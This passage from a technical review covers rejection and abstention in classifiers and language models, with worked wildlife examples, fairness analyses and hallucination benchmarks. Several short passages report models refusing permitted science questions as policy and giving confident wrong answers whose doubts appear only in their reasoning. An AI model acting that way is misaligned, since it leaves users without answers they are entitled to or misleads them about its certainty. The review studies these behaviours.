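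The middle threshold is still not the best choice for every c below 0.78. The lenient threshold has a total loss of 141 + 200c, and moving from it to the middle one prevents 67 errors but adds 100 rejections. Among the options in the table, accepting everything gives the lowest loss if c is above 0.84, the lenient threshold if c is between 0.67 and 0.84, the middle one if c is between 0.11 and 0.67, and the strict one if c is below 0.11. Each of these boundaries is the error rate among the photographs that lie between two neighbouring thresholds.

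Under Chow's rule, which dates from work on character recognition in the 1950s, a system rejects an input if the probability that its predicted label is wrong exceeds c, the penalty for a rejection as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If c is 0.25, the system should accept only labels that are at least 75% likely to be right.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to inputs from unknown classes. Let π be the share of such inputs, and let p_O(x) and p_I(x) be the probability densities of input x among unknown-class and known-class inputs. Write r(x) for the probability that the best available label is wrong, given that the class is known. Rejecting a known-class input costs ε₁, labelling an unknown-class input costs ε₂, and rejecting one costs ε₃. The expected cost of accepting x is proportional to

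(1 − π) p_I(x) r(x) + π p_O(x) ε₂

and the expected cost of rejecting it to

(1 − π) p_I(x) ε₁ + π p_O(x) ε₃

Setting the first to be no larger than the second and dividing by (1 − π) p_I(x) gives the rule: accept x if

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × p_O(x)/p_I(x) ≤ ε₁

With no unknown classes, π is zero and Chow's rule remains.

Suppose any rejection costs 0.25 and labelling a fox costs 1. A photograph looks equally typical of foxes and of known animals, and if the animal is known, the label has a 10% chance of being wrong. When foxes make up 20% of photographs, the left side of the rule is 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.29, which exceeds 0.25, so the system should reject the photograph. When they make up 2%, the left side is 0.12, so the system should accept it. When all rejections cost the same and labelling a fox costs as much as any other error, the rule is equivalent to rejecting any photograph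 whose label is too likely to be wrong, counting any label given to a fox as wrong.

The formula has two ingredients, the risk of a wrong label and the ratio of the densities, and a score that is ideal for one can be poor for the other. Franc and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data for which they know the true probabilities. OSCR is the area under the curve of the same name from the previous section:

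| Confidence score based on | Detection AUROC | OSCR | Error on accepted known-class inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio only | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| Risk of a wrong label only | 0.76 | 0.86 | Cannot meet the limits |
| A tuned combination | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.3% |

For the last column, the system had to accept at least 70% of known-class inputs and at most 20% of unknown-class ones. Such limits are often easier to state than costs. (Franc and colleagues call the resulting error rate selective risk, but they leave out accepted unknown-class inputs. On that definition, the wildlife system's selective risk at the middle threshold would be 24/900 = 2.7% instead of 7.8%.)

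On real images, combining scores helped only slightly. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, the error on accepted known-class inputs was 0.68% for the maximum softmax probability, 0.67% for a nearest-neighbour score and 0.65% for the two together. The combination matched the better of the two scores on both detection AUROC and OSCR. Tuning the balance between the scores requires OOD examples, but the balance is a single number, and Lee and Kang found no measurable loss on unseen datasets when developers tune only one constant.

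Errors can also differ in severity. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC but differ in the total severity of their errors, if a serious error in one takes the place of a minor error in the other. It also proves that AURC and a severity-based score can rank systems in opposite orders. The same holds for any score computed only from the order of right and wrong answers, including AUGRC in its usual form. Weighting each error by its severity, instead of counting all errors equally, would solve this, which is one use for the fifth requirement.

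#### Fixing the error rate instead

An operator may prefer to set a maximum error rate, such as 5% of accepted labels, and seek the highest coverage within that limit. Meeting the limit reliably takes more labelled data than one might expect. Gogulapati accepts a threshold only if a statistical upper bound on its selective risk is below the target. If k of the m accepted images in a calibration set are misclassified, the bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution. Gogulapati considered 315 combinations of confidence score, threshold and sample size, and so set δ to 0.05/315 for all the bounds to hold together with 95% probability.

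With such a small δ, a threshold must accept at least 171 images without an error to meet a 5% target. With 250 calibration images, neither of the two scores based on feature distances could meet the target. With 1,000 images, a threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. Adding the feature distance to entropy and maximum softmax probability lowered coverage to 80.6%.

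These results come from one network and one ID test set. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration images, so it would not hold at the new wildlife sites for a threshold certified at the old ones. If no threshold qualifies, the system accepts nothing and selective risk is undefined. Gogulapati reports it as undefined because a zero would make a system that never answers look perfect.

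### Calibration and proper scores

All the curves above use only the order of the confidence scores. Chow's rule also needs their values, because a confidence of 0.75 has to mean a 75% chance of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in the bin. Proper scores, such as the Brier score and the log loss, combine calibration and ranking in one number, and their expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. It is undefined for foxes, since the classifier gives them no probability at all. A two-outcome version of the Brier score avoids the problem by averaging (confidence − 1)² over correct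 predictions and confidence² over wrong ones.

Neither calibration error nor the Brier score reliably shows how well a system's confidence can be used to reject its errors. Suppose one version of the wildlife system gives every photograph a confidence of 0.753, its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't separate correct labels from wrong ones. Another version gives 0.99 to every correct label and 0.98 to every wrong one. A threshold between the two values would remove all its errors, yet its calibration error is 0.23, and its Brier score is worse than that of the constant version (0.24 against 0.19). The example also contradicts Ao and colleagues, who attribute the ideal risk-coverage curve to a perfectly calibrated model, because that curve requires confidence to rank every correct label above every wrong one.

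Developers can often repair calibration by rescaling the scores using a few hundred labelled examples. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AURC and AUGRC unchanged. But calibration carried over poorly to OOD data in the study by Wenzel and colleagues, so the repair may not last under a shift. A threshold of 0.75 that was right for a rejection cost of 0.25 at the old sites could then accept labels at the new sites that are wrong far more than a quarter of the time.

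## What rejection does to rare classes and small groups

At the middle threshold, the wildlife system rejects 100 of the 1,000 known animals. Its accuracy on the other 900 is 97.3%, compared with 94.1% before any rejection. But accuracy on accepted inputs (selective accuracy, or one minus selective risk) is still an average over classes. Suppose that the 100 rejected photographs show 72 deer, 15 of them mislabelled, and 28 lynx, 20 of them mislabelled:

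| | Deer | Lynx | All known animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without rejection | 931 of 950 (98%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 94.1% |
| Coverage | 878 of 950 (92%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 90% |
| Accuracy on accepted photographs | 874 of 878 (99.5%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 97.3% |
| Silent failures, before and after | 19 → 4 | 40 → 20 | 59 → 24 |

Accuracy on the accepted lynx falls because the threshold rejects eight of the ten correctly labelled lynx but only half of the mislabelled ones. Rejection can't add silent failures, and here it halves them for lynx. Whether the park benefits depends on what happens to the rejected photographs. If someone labels all 28 rejected lynx correctly, 30 of the 50 lynx end up with the right label, compared with 10 without rejection. If nobody looks at the rejected photographs, only 2 do.

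### Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained standard models on five datasets in which an attribute is spuriously linked to the label. They grouped inputs by combination of label and attribute, then raised the rejection threshold. Overall accuracy on accepted inputs rose on every dataset, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy didn't always benefit. On CelebA, its accuracy fell as coverage fell. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and a version of CheXpert, its accuracy rose in some ranges of coverage and fell in others. On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

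The CheXpert task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients may be undiagnosed, so they are the ones a doctor most needs to find.

To test whether rejection favours some groups, Jones and colleagues compare each system with a "group-agnostic reference", which accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. For the wildlife system, the reference would accept 93% of the correct labels and 41% of the wrong ones in each class. Accuracy on accepted lynx would be about 36%, compared with 9% for the real system. In the experiments, the real systems did substantially worse than their references on the worst group.

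### When rejection lowers a group's accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin of each prediction, which is its confidence if the label is right and minus its confidence if the label is wrong. Confidence is zero when a two-class model considers both classes equally likely. A threshold τ therefore accepts correct predictions with margins of τ or more and wrong ones with margins of −τ or less. If F is the cumulative distribution function of a group's margins, accuracy on its accepted inputs is

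A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)]

Their theorem requires the margins to be symmetric about their mean and the logarithm of F to be concave below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution. Under those conditions, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if the group's accuracy without rejection is at least 50%, and never rises if it is below 50%. For groups with normally distributed margins, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1, the formula gives:

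| Accuracy without rejection | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 47% | 93% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 20% | 47% | 7% |

In the bottom row, most margins are negative, so the bell curve is centred left of zero. The accepted wrong predictions lie near its centre, and the accepted correct ones lie far out in its right tail. A bell curve falls proportionally faster farther from its centre, so a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the correct predictions than of the wrong ones.

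Recent experiments by Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, allow a rough check of the 50% boundary. They tested three vision-language models on Waterbirds without further training. In one version, the models chose between the names "waterbird" and "landbird", and in the other they used the names of 200 species. The confidence score was the gap between the two highest class scores, which for two classes ranks images as the confidence of Jones and colleagues does. The table shows how the error rates on accepted images changed when the target coverage fell from 90% to 70%:

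| Model and names | Worst-group error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, two names | 57.2% → 60.8% | 27.9% → 24.6% |
| LAION CLIP, two names | 73.0% → 78.6% | 37.2% → 34.7% |
| SigLIP, two names | 51.2% → 52.7% | 14.6% → 10.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP, species names | 30.6% → 24.0% | 12.6% → 6.9% |
| LAION CLIP, species names | 30.0% → 21.4% | 10.0% → 5.0% |
| SigLIP, species names | 6.7% → 3.5% | 2.8% → 0.7% |

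Stricter rejection raised the worst group's error rate in the three cases where it started above 50% and lowered it in the three where it started below. The effect also depends on the confidence score. When Sahoo and colleagues used the highest class score, worst-group error fell slightly for both CLIP models with two names, although it stayed above 50%. That score isn't near zero when a model is undecided, so its margins are unlikely to form the single symmetric curve that the theorem assumes.

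Accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee that a group benefits from rejection either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert were above 50%, but their margins were skewed towards confident errors, and their accuracy rose and then fell as more predictions were rejected.

### Coverage and accuracy for each group

The simplest remedy is to publish a table like the first one in this section, with the coverage and selective accuracy of every class or group. This requires little beyond the labels, but the figures for small groups are noisy. With 2 of 22 accepted lynx correct, the 95% Wilson interval for selective accuracy runs from 3% to 28%, which overlaps the interval of 11% to 33% for accuracy on all 50 lynx. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the system accepts at least 25 of its images. That rule would leave the lynx accuracy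 blank, so the table should still show that only 44% of lynx were accepted. Sahoo and colleagues also report a coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus that of the least-covered group. Here it is 46 points.

A class-balanced average can reveal part of the problem when there are many classes. In the malware study by Williams and colleagues, the system with the strictest rejection rule named a hacking group for 79% of samples and was right on 98% of those. It made 87% fewer errors than a classifier that always answered, but also 14% fewer correct attributions. If rejections count as misses, overall recall falls from 90% to 78%, while the unweighted average recall over the twelve groups falls from 87% to 69%. The lost correct attributions therefore came disproportionately from the rarer groups.

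Medical systems can also gain most of their selective accuracy from the easier class. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a system on gastrointestinal images with a different resolution from the training images. When the system answered only the most confident quarter of cases, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. Specificity, the recall on normal cases, rose from 84.5% to 98.5%, but sensitivity, the recall on abnormal cases, rose only from 46.1% to 61.1%. These figures imply that the system correctly flagged only about one in eight abnormal cases and deferred roughly four in five. It can help clear normal cases, but experts still have to find most of the abnormalities. When the images were split at random instead, with no shift in resolution, the most confident quarter contained no errors.

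Sensitivity rose here despite starting below 50%, although the theorem by Jones and colleagues predicts a fall. The margins of the abnormal cases probably didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

Reporting results by group can miss disparities if the groups are poorly chosen. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for subgroups on which classifiers with no rejection option performed poorly. Performance varied more across the subgroups it found than across those defined by recorded patient or scan data. Accuracy in the subgroups it found ranged from 61% to 92%, though differences in disease prevalence may explain part of that range.

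Coverage figures can also expose misuse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could cite uncertainty as a reason to defer decisions on people it would rather not serve. Selective accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this, because it excludes deferred cases.

### Balanced error with rejection

Traub and colleagues want scores for rejection to accommodate measures such as balanced accuracy. One option is to replace selective risk in the risk-coverage curve with balanced selective error, which averages the error rates of the accepted inputs over the K classes:

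balanced selective error = (1/K) Σ_k P(wrong label | accepted, class k)

For the wildlife system, this rises from 41.0% without rejection to 45.7% at the middle threshold, while ordinary selective risk on known animals falls from 5.9% to 2.7%.

Generalised risk can also be balanced by dividing each class's silent failures by all of its inputs, including rejected ones. This score falls from 41.0% to 20.2%. It moves in the opposite direction from the first balanced score because it measures how many errors get through, while the first measures how reliable the accepted labels are. It suits a park where staff review every rejected photograph. However, rejecting every lynx would also improve this score, so it should be reported with each class's coverage. The first score would be undefined in that case because the system would accept no lynx.

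Balancing also makes the area under a curve more sensitive to individual errors on lynx. Traub and colleagues caution that error measures with more varied values may worsen AURC's overweighting of confident mistakes, which is another reason to prefer AUGRC.

### Rejection rules for long-tailed data

A balanced score can reveal a failure on rare classes, but the system still needs a rejection rule that avoids the failure. *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) studies long-tailed data, where a few "head" classes have many examples and many "tail" classes have few. It shows that Chow's rule, which rejects any input whose predicted label is too likely to be wrong, can be far from optimal for balanced selective error.

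Each error's weight depends on which inputs the system rejects, and rejecting more lynx makes each remaining lynx error count for more. Without rejection, one lynx error counts as much as 19 deer errors. At the middle threshold, the system accepts 878 deer and 22 lynx, so one lynx error counts as much as 40 deer errors.

Let η_y(x) be the probability that input x belongs to class y, and let c be the cost of a rejection. If each class is its own group, the optimal system gives x the label with the largest η_y(x)/α_y, and rejects x if

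Σ_y η_y(x)/α_y − max_y η_y(x)/α_y − Σ_y μ_y η_y(x) > c

Here α_y is K times the share of all inputs that belong to class y and are accepted. The first two terms give the expected penalty for a wrong label, with more weight on classes that are rare among accepted inputs. The μ_y adjust how readily the system accepts each class. With the weights from the middle threshold, the system would choose "lynx" over "deer" whenever the probability of lynx exceeded 1/41, or 2.4%. That would raise many false alarms, which can also happen when a system without rejection is tuned for balanced accuracy.

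Narasimhan and colleagues turn this into a "plug-in" rule for networks that are already trained. Their procedure starts with a guess for α, applies the rule to held-out data, measures the share of each group that is accepted, updates α and repeats. They try several values of μ and keep the one with the lowest balanced error on labelled validation data. With two groups, head and tail, there is only one number to tune.

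They compared the plug-in rule with Chow's rule on long-tailed versions of three image collections. They also tried Chow's rule on networks retrained to do well on their worst group, the remedy that Jones and colleagues propose. The table gives areas under the error curves across rejection rates, where lower is better, with the plug-in rule tuned for the score in each row:

| Dataset and error | Chow's rule | Chow's rule after retraining | Plug-in rule |
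|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 0.509 | 0.325 | 0.292 |
| CIFAR-100, worst group | 0.883 | 0.333 | 0.321 |
| ImageNet, balanced | 0.409 | 0.197 | 0.205 |
| ImageNet, worst group | 0.685 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| iNaturalist, balanced | 0.131 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| iNaturalist, worst group | 0.162 | 0.117 | 0.113 |

The plug-in rule is much better than ordinary Chow's rule on the first two datasets but about as good as retraining, so its main advantage is that it doesn't change the network. In favor of retraining, Jones and colleagues found that after training with Group DRO, the worst group's accuracy improved consistently as coverage fell, though the method needs group labels for the training data.

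Chow's rule still had the lowest ordinary error, so protecting the tail with either remedy means accepting more errors overall. The scores also average over only two groups, so better results on other tail classes can hide a failure on one. The training and test sets had the same class proportions, so the experiments don't show how the tuned weights would perform where those proportions change.

### Whether coverage should be equal

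Another possible remedy is to require the same coverage in every group, but this can force the system to answer where it has little basis for judgement. In the running example, raising lynx coverage from 44% to 90% would mean accepting 23 more lynx, of which at most 8 have correct labels. Silent failures on lynx would therefore rise from 20 to at least 35. Lowering deer coverage to 44% instead would send another 460 deer to the reviewers, nearly all of them correctly labelled.

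A system can also easily equalize coverage without improving accuracy. Rejecting a random tenth of the photographs would give coverage of about 90% for both animals, but accuracy would stay near 94% overall and 20% on lynx. Sahoo and colleagues prove that coverage is equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. A score that is correctly lower for a difficult group cannot meet that condition.

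They therefore compare any reduction in the coverage gap with what adding random noise would achieve. On Waterbirds with species names, using the highest class score instead of the difference between the top two cut the coverage gap from 13–22 points to 4–6. Overall error rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, less than it would have if noise had been added to get the same reduction. On NICO++, whose groups are settings such as grass or dim light, the same change raised error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI CLIP, the change was no better there than adding noise.

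Low coverage isn't always justified, though. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so rejection can disproportionately exclude the groups that the training data already under-represents. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes classifying small subgroups consistently with the broader groups they belong to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This avoids rejecting people merely because their subgroup is small, but the predictions could be wrong if the subgroup differs from the broader group.

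Comparing coverage separately for correct and wrong labels helps to tell justified caution from a faulty confidence score:

| Share accepted at the middle threshold | Deer | Lynx |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 874 of 931 (94%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Mislabelled | 4 of 19 (21%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The system is more likely to accept a lynx when its label is wrong, so the classifier's extra mistakes on lynx are not the only reason lynx coverage is low. If they were, each row would show similar rates for the two animals. Sahoo and colleagues found a milder version of this fault on Waterbirds. Even among correctly labelled birds, those on their usual background tended to get higher confidence than those on the other background, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72. The system would therefore reject some correct labels because of the background, and a better confidence score could recover them without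 accepting more wrong ones.

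## Accuracy, abstention and unfamiliar inputs in language models

A language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, can decline to answer by writing "I don't know", whereas the deer-and-lynx classifier can decline only if someone adds a confidence threshold. Researchers call declining to answer abstention, and testers want to know whether a model abstains on the right questions. To study unfamiliar inputs, they also have to find some, which is harder for a language model than for a classifier.

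### Finding unfamiliar inputs

An input is OOD relative to some training data, and for most leading models nobody outside the developer knows what that data was. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that most mainstream vision-language models are either closed or released with their parameters but not their training data. Testers also can't use the usual method for classifiers, which is to test on classes that were absent from training, because these models have no fixed list of classes and a tester can't confirm that a concept was missing from such a large training set.

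Evaluators therefore use inputs that are probably unfamiliar, or questions on which a definite answer is a mistake whatever the model has seen:

| Kind of input | Example | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered style | A film review rewritten in Shakespearean English | Yes |
| Event after the training cutoff | Who holds an office that changed hands last month | Yes, but the model could not have learned it |
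| Question with no answer | A dosage question that leaves out the patient's weight | No |
| Rare domain | A detail of a specialist regulation | Yes |

A question with no answer is like a fox shown to the wildlife classifier, because in both cases every definite answer is wrong. Questions in an altered style or from a rare domain are closer to shifted inputs from known classes. A tester can be fairly sure that the training data lacked the answer only when the question is about events after the training cutoff.

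For the rest, testers have to guess, and may guess badly. The riddle of whether a pound of lead weighs more than a pound of feathers is well known and probably appears on many web pages, yet *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training data may seldom contain it.

### How OODBench selects its images

Lin and colleagues ask how well a model is likely to have learned something, rather than whether it has seen it. They count an object in a photograph as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject or looks unlike its usual form. A lynx at the edge of a wedding photograph would meet the first condition, and a lynx that has lost half its fur would meet the second. Since the categories are common, these are shifted known-class inputs.

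To find such objects in bulk, the researchers use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often an image x and a description c occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) × p(c)) ]

Nobody can compute these probabilities for undisclosed data, so Lin and colleagues estimate PMI with contrastive models, which learn to pick an image's caption from several candidates. In theory, an optimally trained model's score rises with PMI, apart from an offset that depends only on the image. If the photograph contains a lynx but "lynx" gets an unusually low score or rank, the link between the photograph and the word is probably weak.

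Objects that all the contrastive models flagged formed the "hard" set, and those that only some flagged formed the "simple" set. After a human check, this process produced about 77,000 yes-or-no items, from which the researchers randomly sampled 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard ones. The ten vision-language models they tested did notably worse on these items than on ordinary ones.

Lin and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that the benchmark's items are OOD. The items have negligible overlap in meaning with the training data of open-source models. They are statistically equivalent to OOD items from the training side. Both open and closed models perform worse on them.

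The drop in performance is the weakest evidence that OODBench's images are out of distribution, because a small or half-hidden object is hard to recognise even for a model that has seen thousands like it. Choosing items on which several models score poorly favours difficult images, much as ImageNet-A did. The equivalence with training-side items suggests that similar images also occur in training, and that "OOD" here means poorly learned rather than absent from the training data. The overlap test is more direct, but researchers can run it only where the training data are public. OODBench is therefore a reasonable test of common objects in awkward views, but a low score doesn't show that a model never saw such images.

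### Separating wrong answers from withheld ones

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. Suppose that three invented models answer the same 100 questions. Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, a the number of abstentions and n the total:

| | Formula | Always answers | Abstains when unsure | Almost always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, withheld | c, i, a | 50, 50, 0 | 45, 10, 45 | 5, 0, 95 |
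| Accuracy | c / n | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Refusal rate | a / n | 0% | 45% | 95% |
| Accuracy among answered | c / (c + i) | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (n − c) | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / n | 0 | 35 | 5 |

DecodingTrust, a 2023 test suite for GPT models, used the first three scores in the table. Refusal rate is one minus coverage, and accuracy among answered questions is one minus selective risk. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions. Accuracy among answered questions and the hallucination rate both look perfect for the model that almost always abstains, so neither is very informative without accuracy or the refusal rate.

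A model may withhold an answer for reasons other than ignorance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, refuses some scientific questions as a matter of policy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests in which the company Vals AI passed refused questions on to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Counting refusals as failures instead lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. A report of refusals should therefore separate those due to policy from those due to a lack of knowledge.

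### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. A model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

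"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair that contains invented facts.

Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

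p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds the target.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. With a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this target, but their formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds. A target of 0 gives ordinary accuracy, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The rule is Chow's rule in other units, with 1 − t as the penalty for a rejection.

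The proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker and doesn't establish how much of real models' guessing comes from how people grade them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. The other is training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

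Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Grading matters later, when developers could train the model to withhold such answers.

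### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, for which an automated agent wrote 6,000 short factual questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software, and models answer them without search or other tools. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025, so the benchmark mostly tests specialist knowledge rather than knowledge of recent events.

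The main score is the net score from the table above. It subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Partially correct answers are a separate category and score zero.

In the first results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all questions, so its net score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of only 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

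Later models do much better. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts the best net score at 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but only the third-best net score:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
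|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

The approximate figures follow from the published ones and the formulas. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answers about 9 more correctly, but also about 17 more incorrectly. An earlier edition from Artificial Analysis contains a clearer reversal, between two models with nearly the same accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. The newer model answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 40% for the older one.

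Across 86 models, net scores on Artificial Analysis's public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. This suggests that the models had not memorised the public questions.

#### How large the penalty should be

The one-point penalty is a choice, and it affects which of the two leading models ranks first. With a penalty of λ points per wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score about 68 − 22λ and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 − 5λ. Fable 5.1 leads if λ is below about 0.54, which corresponds to a confidence target of 35%. A student looking for ideas to check might accept a target that low, but a pharmacist would need a higher one.

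Kalai and colleagues concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but that varies with the question, the application and the user. They argue that stating the target matters more than choosing the right one, because a model that is told the target can adjust to it, and a single model might then be best at every target. The calculation for Fable 5.1 keeps the model's answers fixed, so it can't show how they would change under a stricter instruction. In AA-Omniscience, models are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but "confident" isn't defined.

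Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of its broader Intelligence Index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model that never answered would receive the full 5%.

#### Models that abstain too much

Penalizing wrong answers can favor models that abstain. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36. They reply that models rarely abstained that much in practice. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. A net score of 0 is also now far below the scores of the best models.

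The hallucination rate is more vulnerable, since abstaining can only lower it. In an earlier edition from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, 4%. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it can have answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Such a model may suit a system that passes unanswered questions to a search engine, but a user who relies on the model alone would get fewer answers from it than from Gemini 4 Carbon.

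### AbstentionBench

All the questions in AA-Omniscience have answers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, study questions that a model should not answer definitively, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the user hasn't given its weight. They combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, along with answerable ones, and tested 20 models. The questions fall into six groups:

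- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and deleted the context before the final question, keeping the original problems for comparison. For changing facts, they counted a question as unanswerable if its correct answer had changed after the models' most recent knowledge cutoff.

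Their main score is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out a false assumption also counts as abstaining. They also measure precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, and find it generally high. But as with lynx, precision would be lower on a set where unanswerable questions were rarer.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy did not consistently predict abstention, since more accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing context but less often on questions whose answers had changed. A language model judged all the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled, so small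 differences in recall may reflect its errors.

The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they are based on. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even though reasoning training raises accuracy. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

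An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports the argument about incentives more directly than the proof does. They tested versions of the Tülu 3 model saved after successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It then got worse in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. This decline would be expected if that stage gives no reward for abstaining, but the evidence comes from a single family of models.

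The tested models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so the recall figures are weak evidence about current systems. The recent AA-Omniscience results show that some newer models withhold most of the answers they would get wrong, but not whether those models notice a false assumption or a missing detail.

#### Whether models follow a stated target

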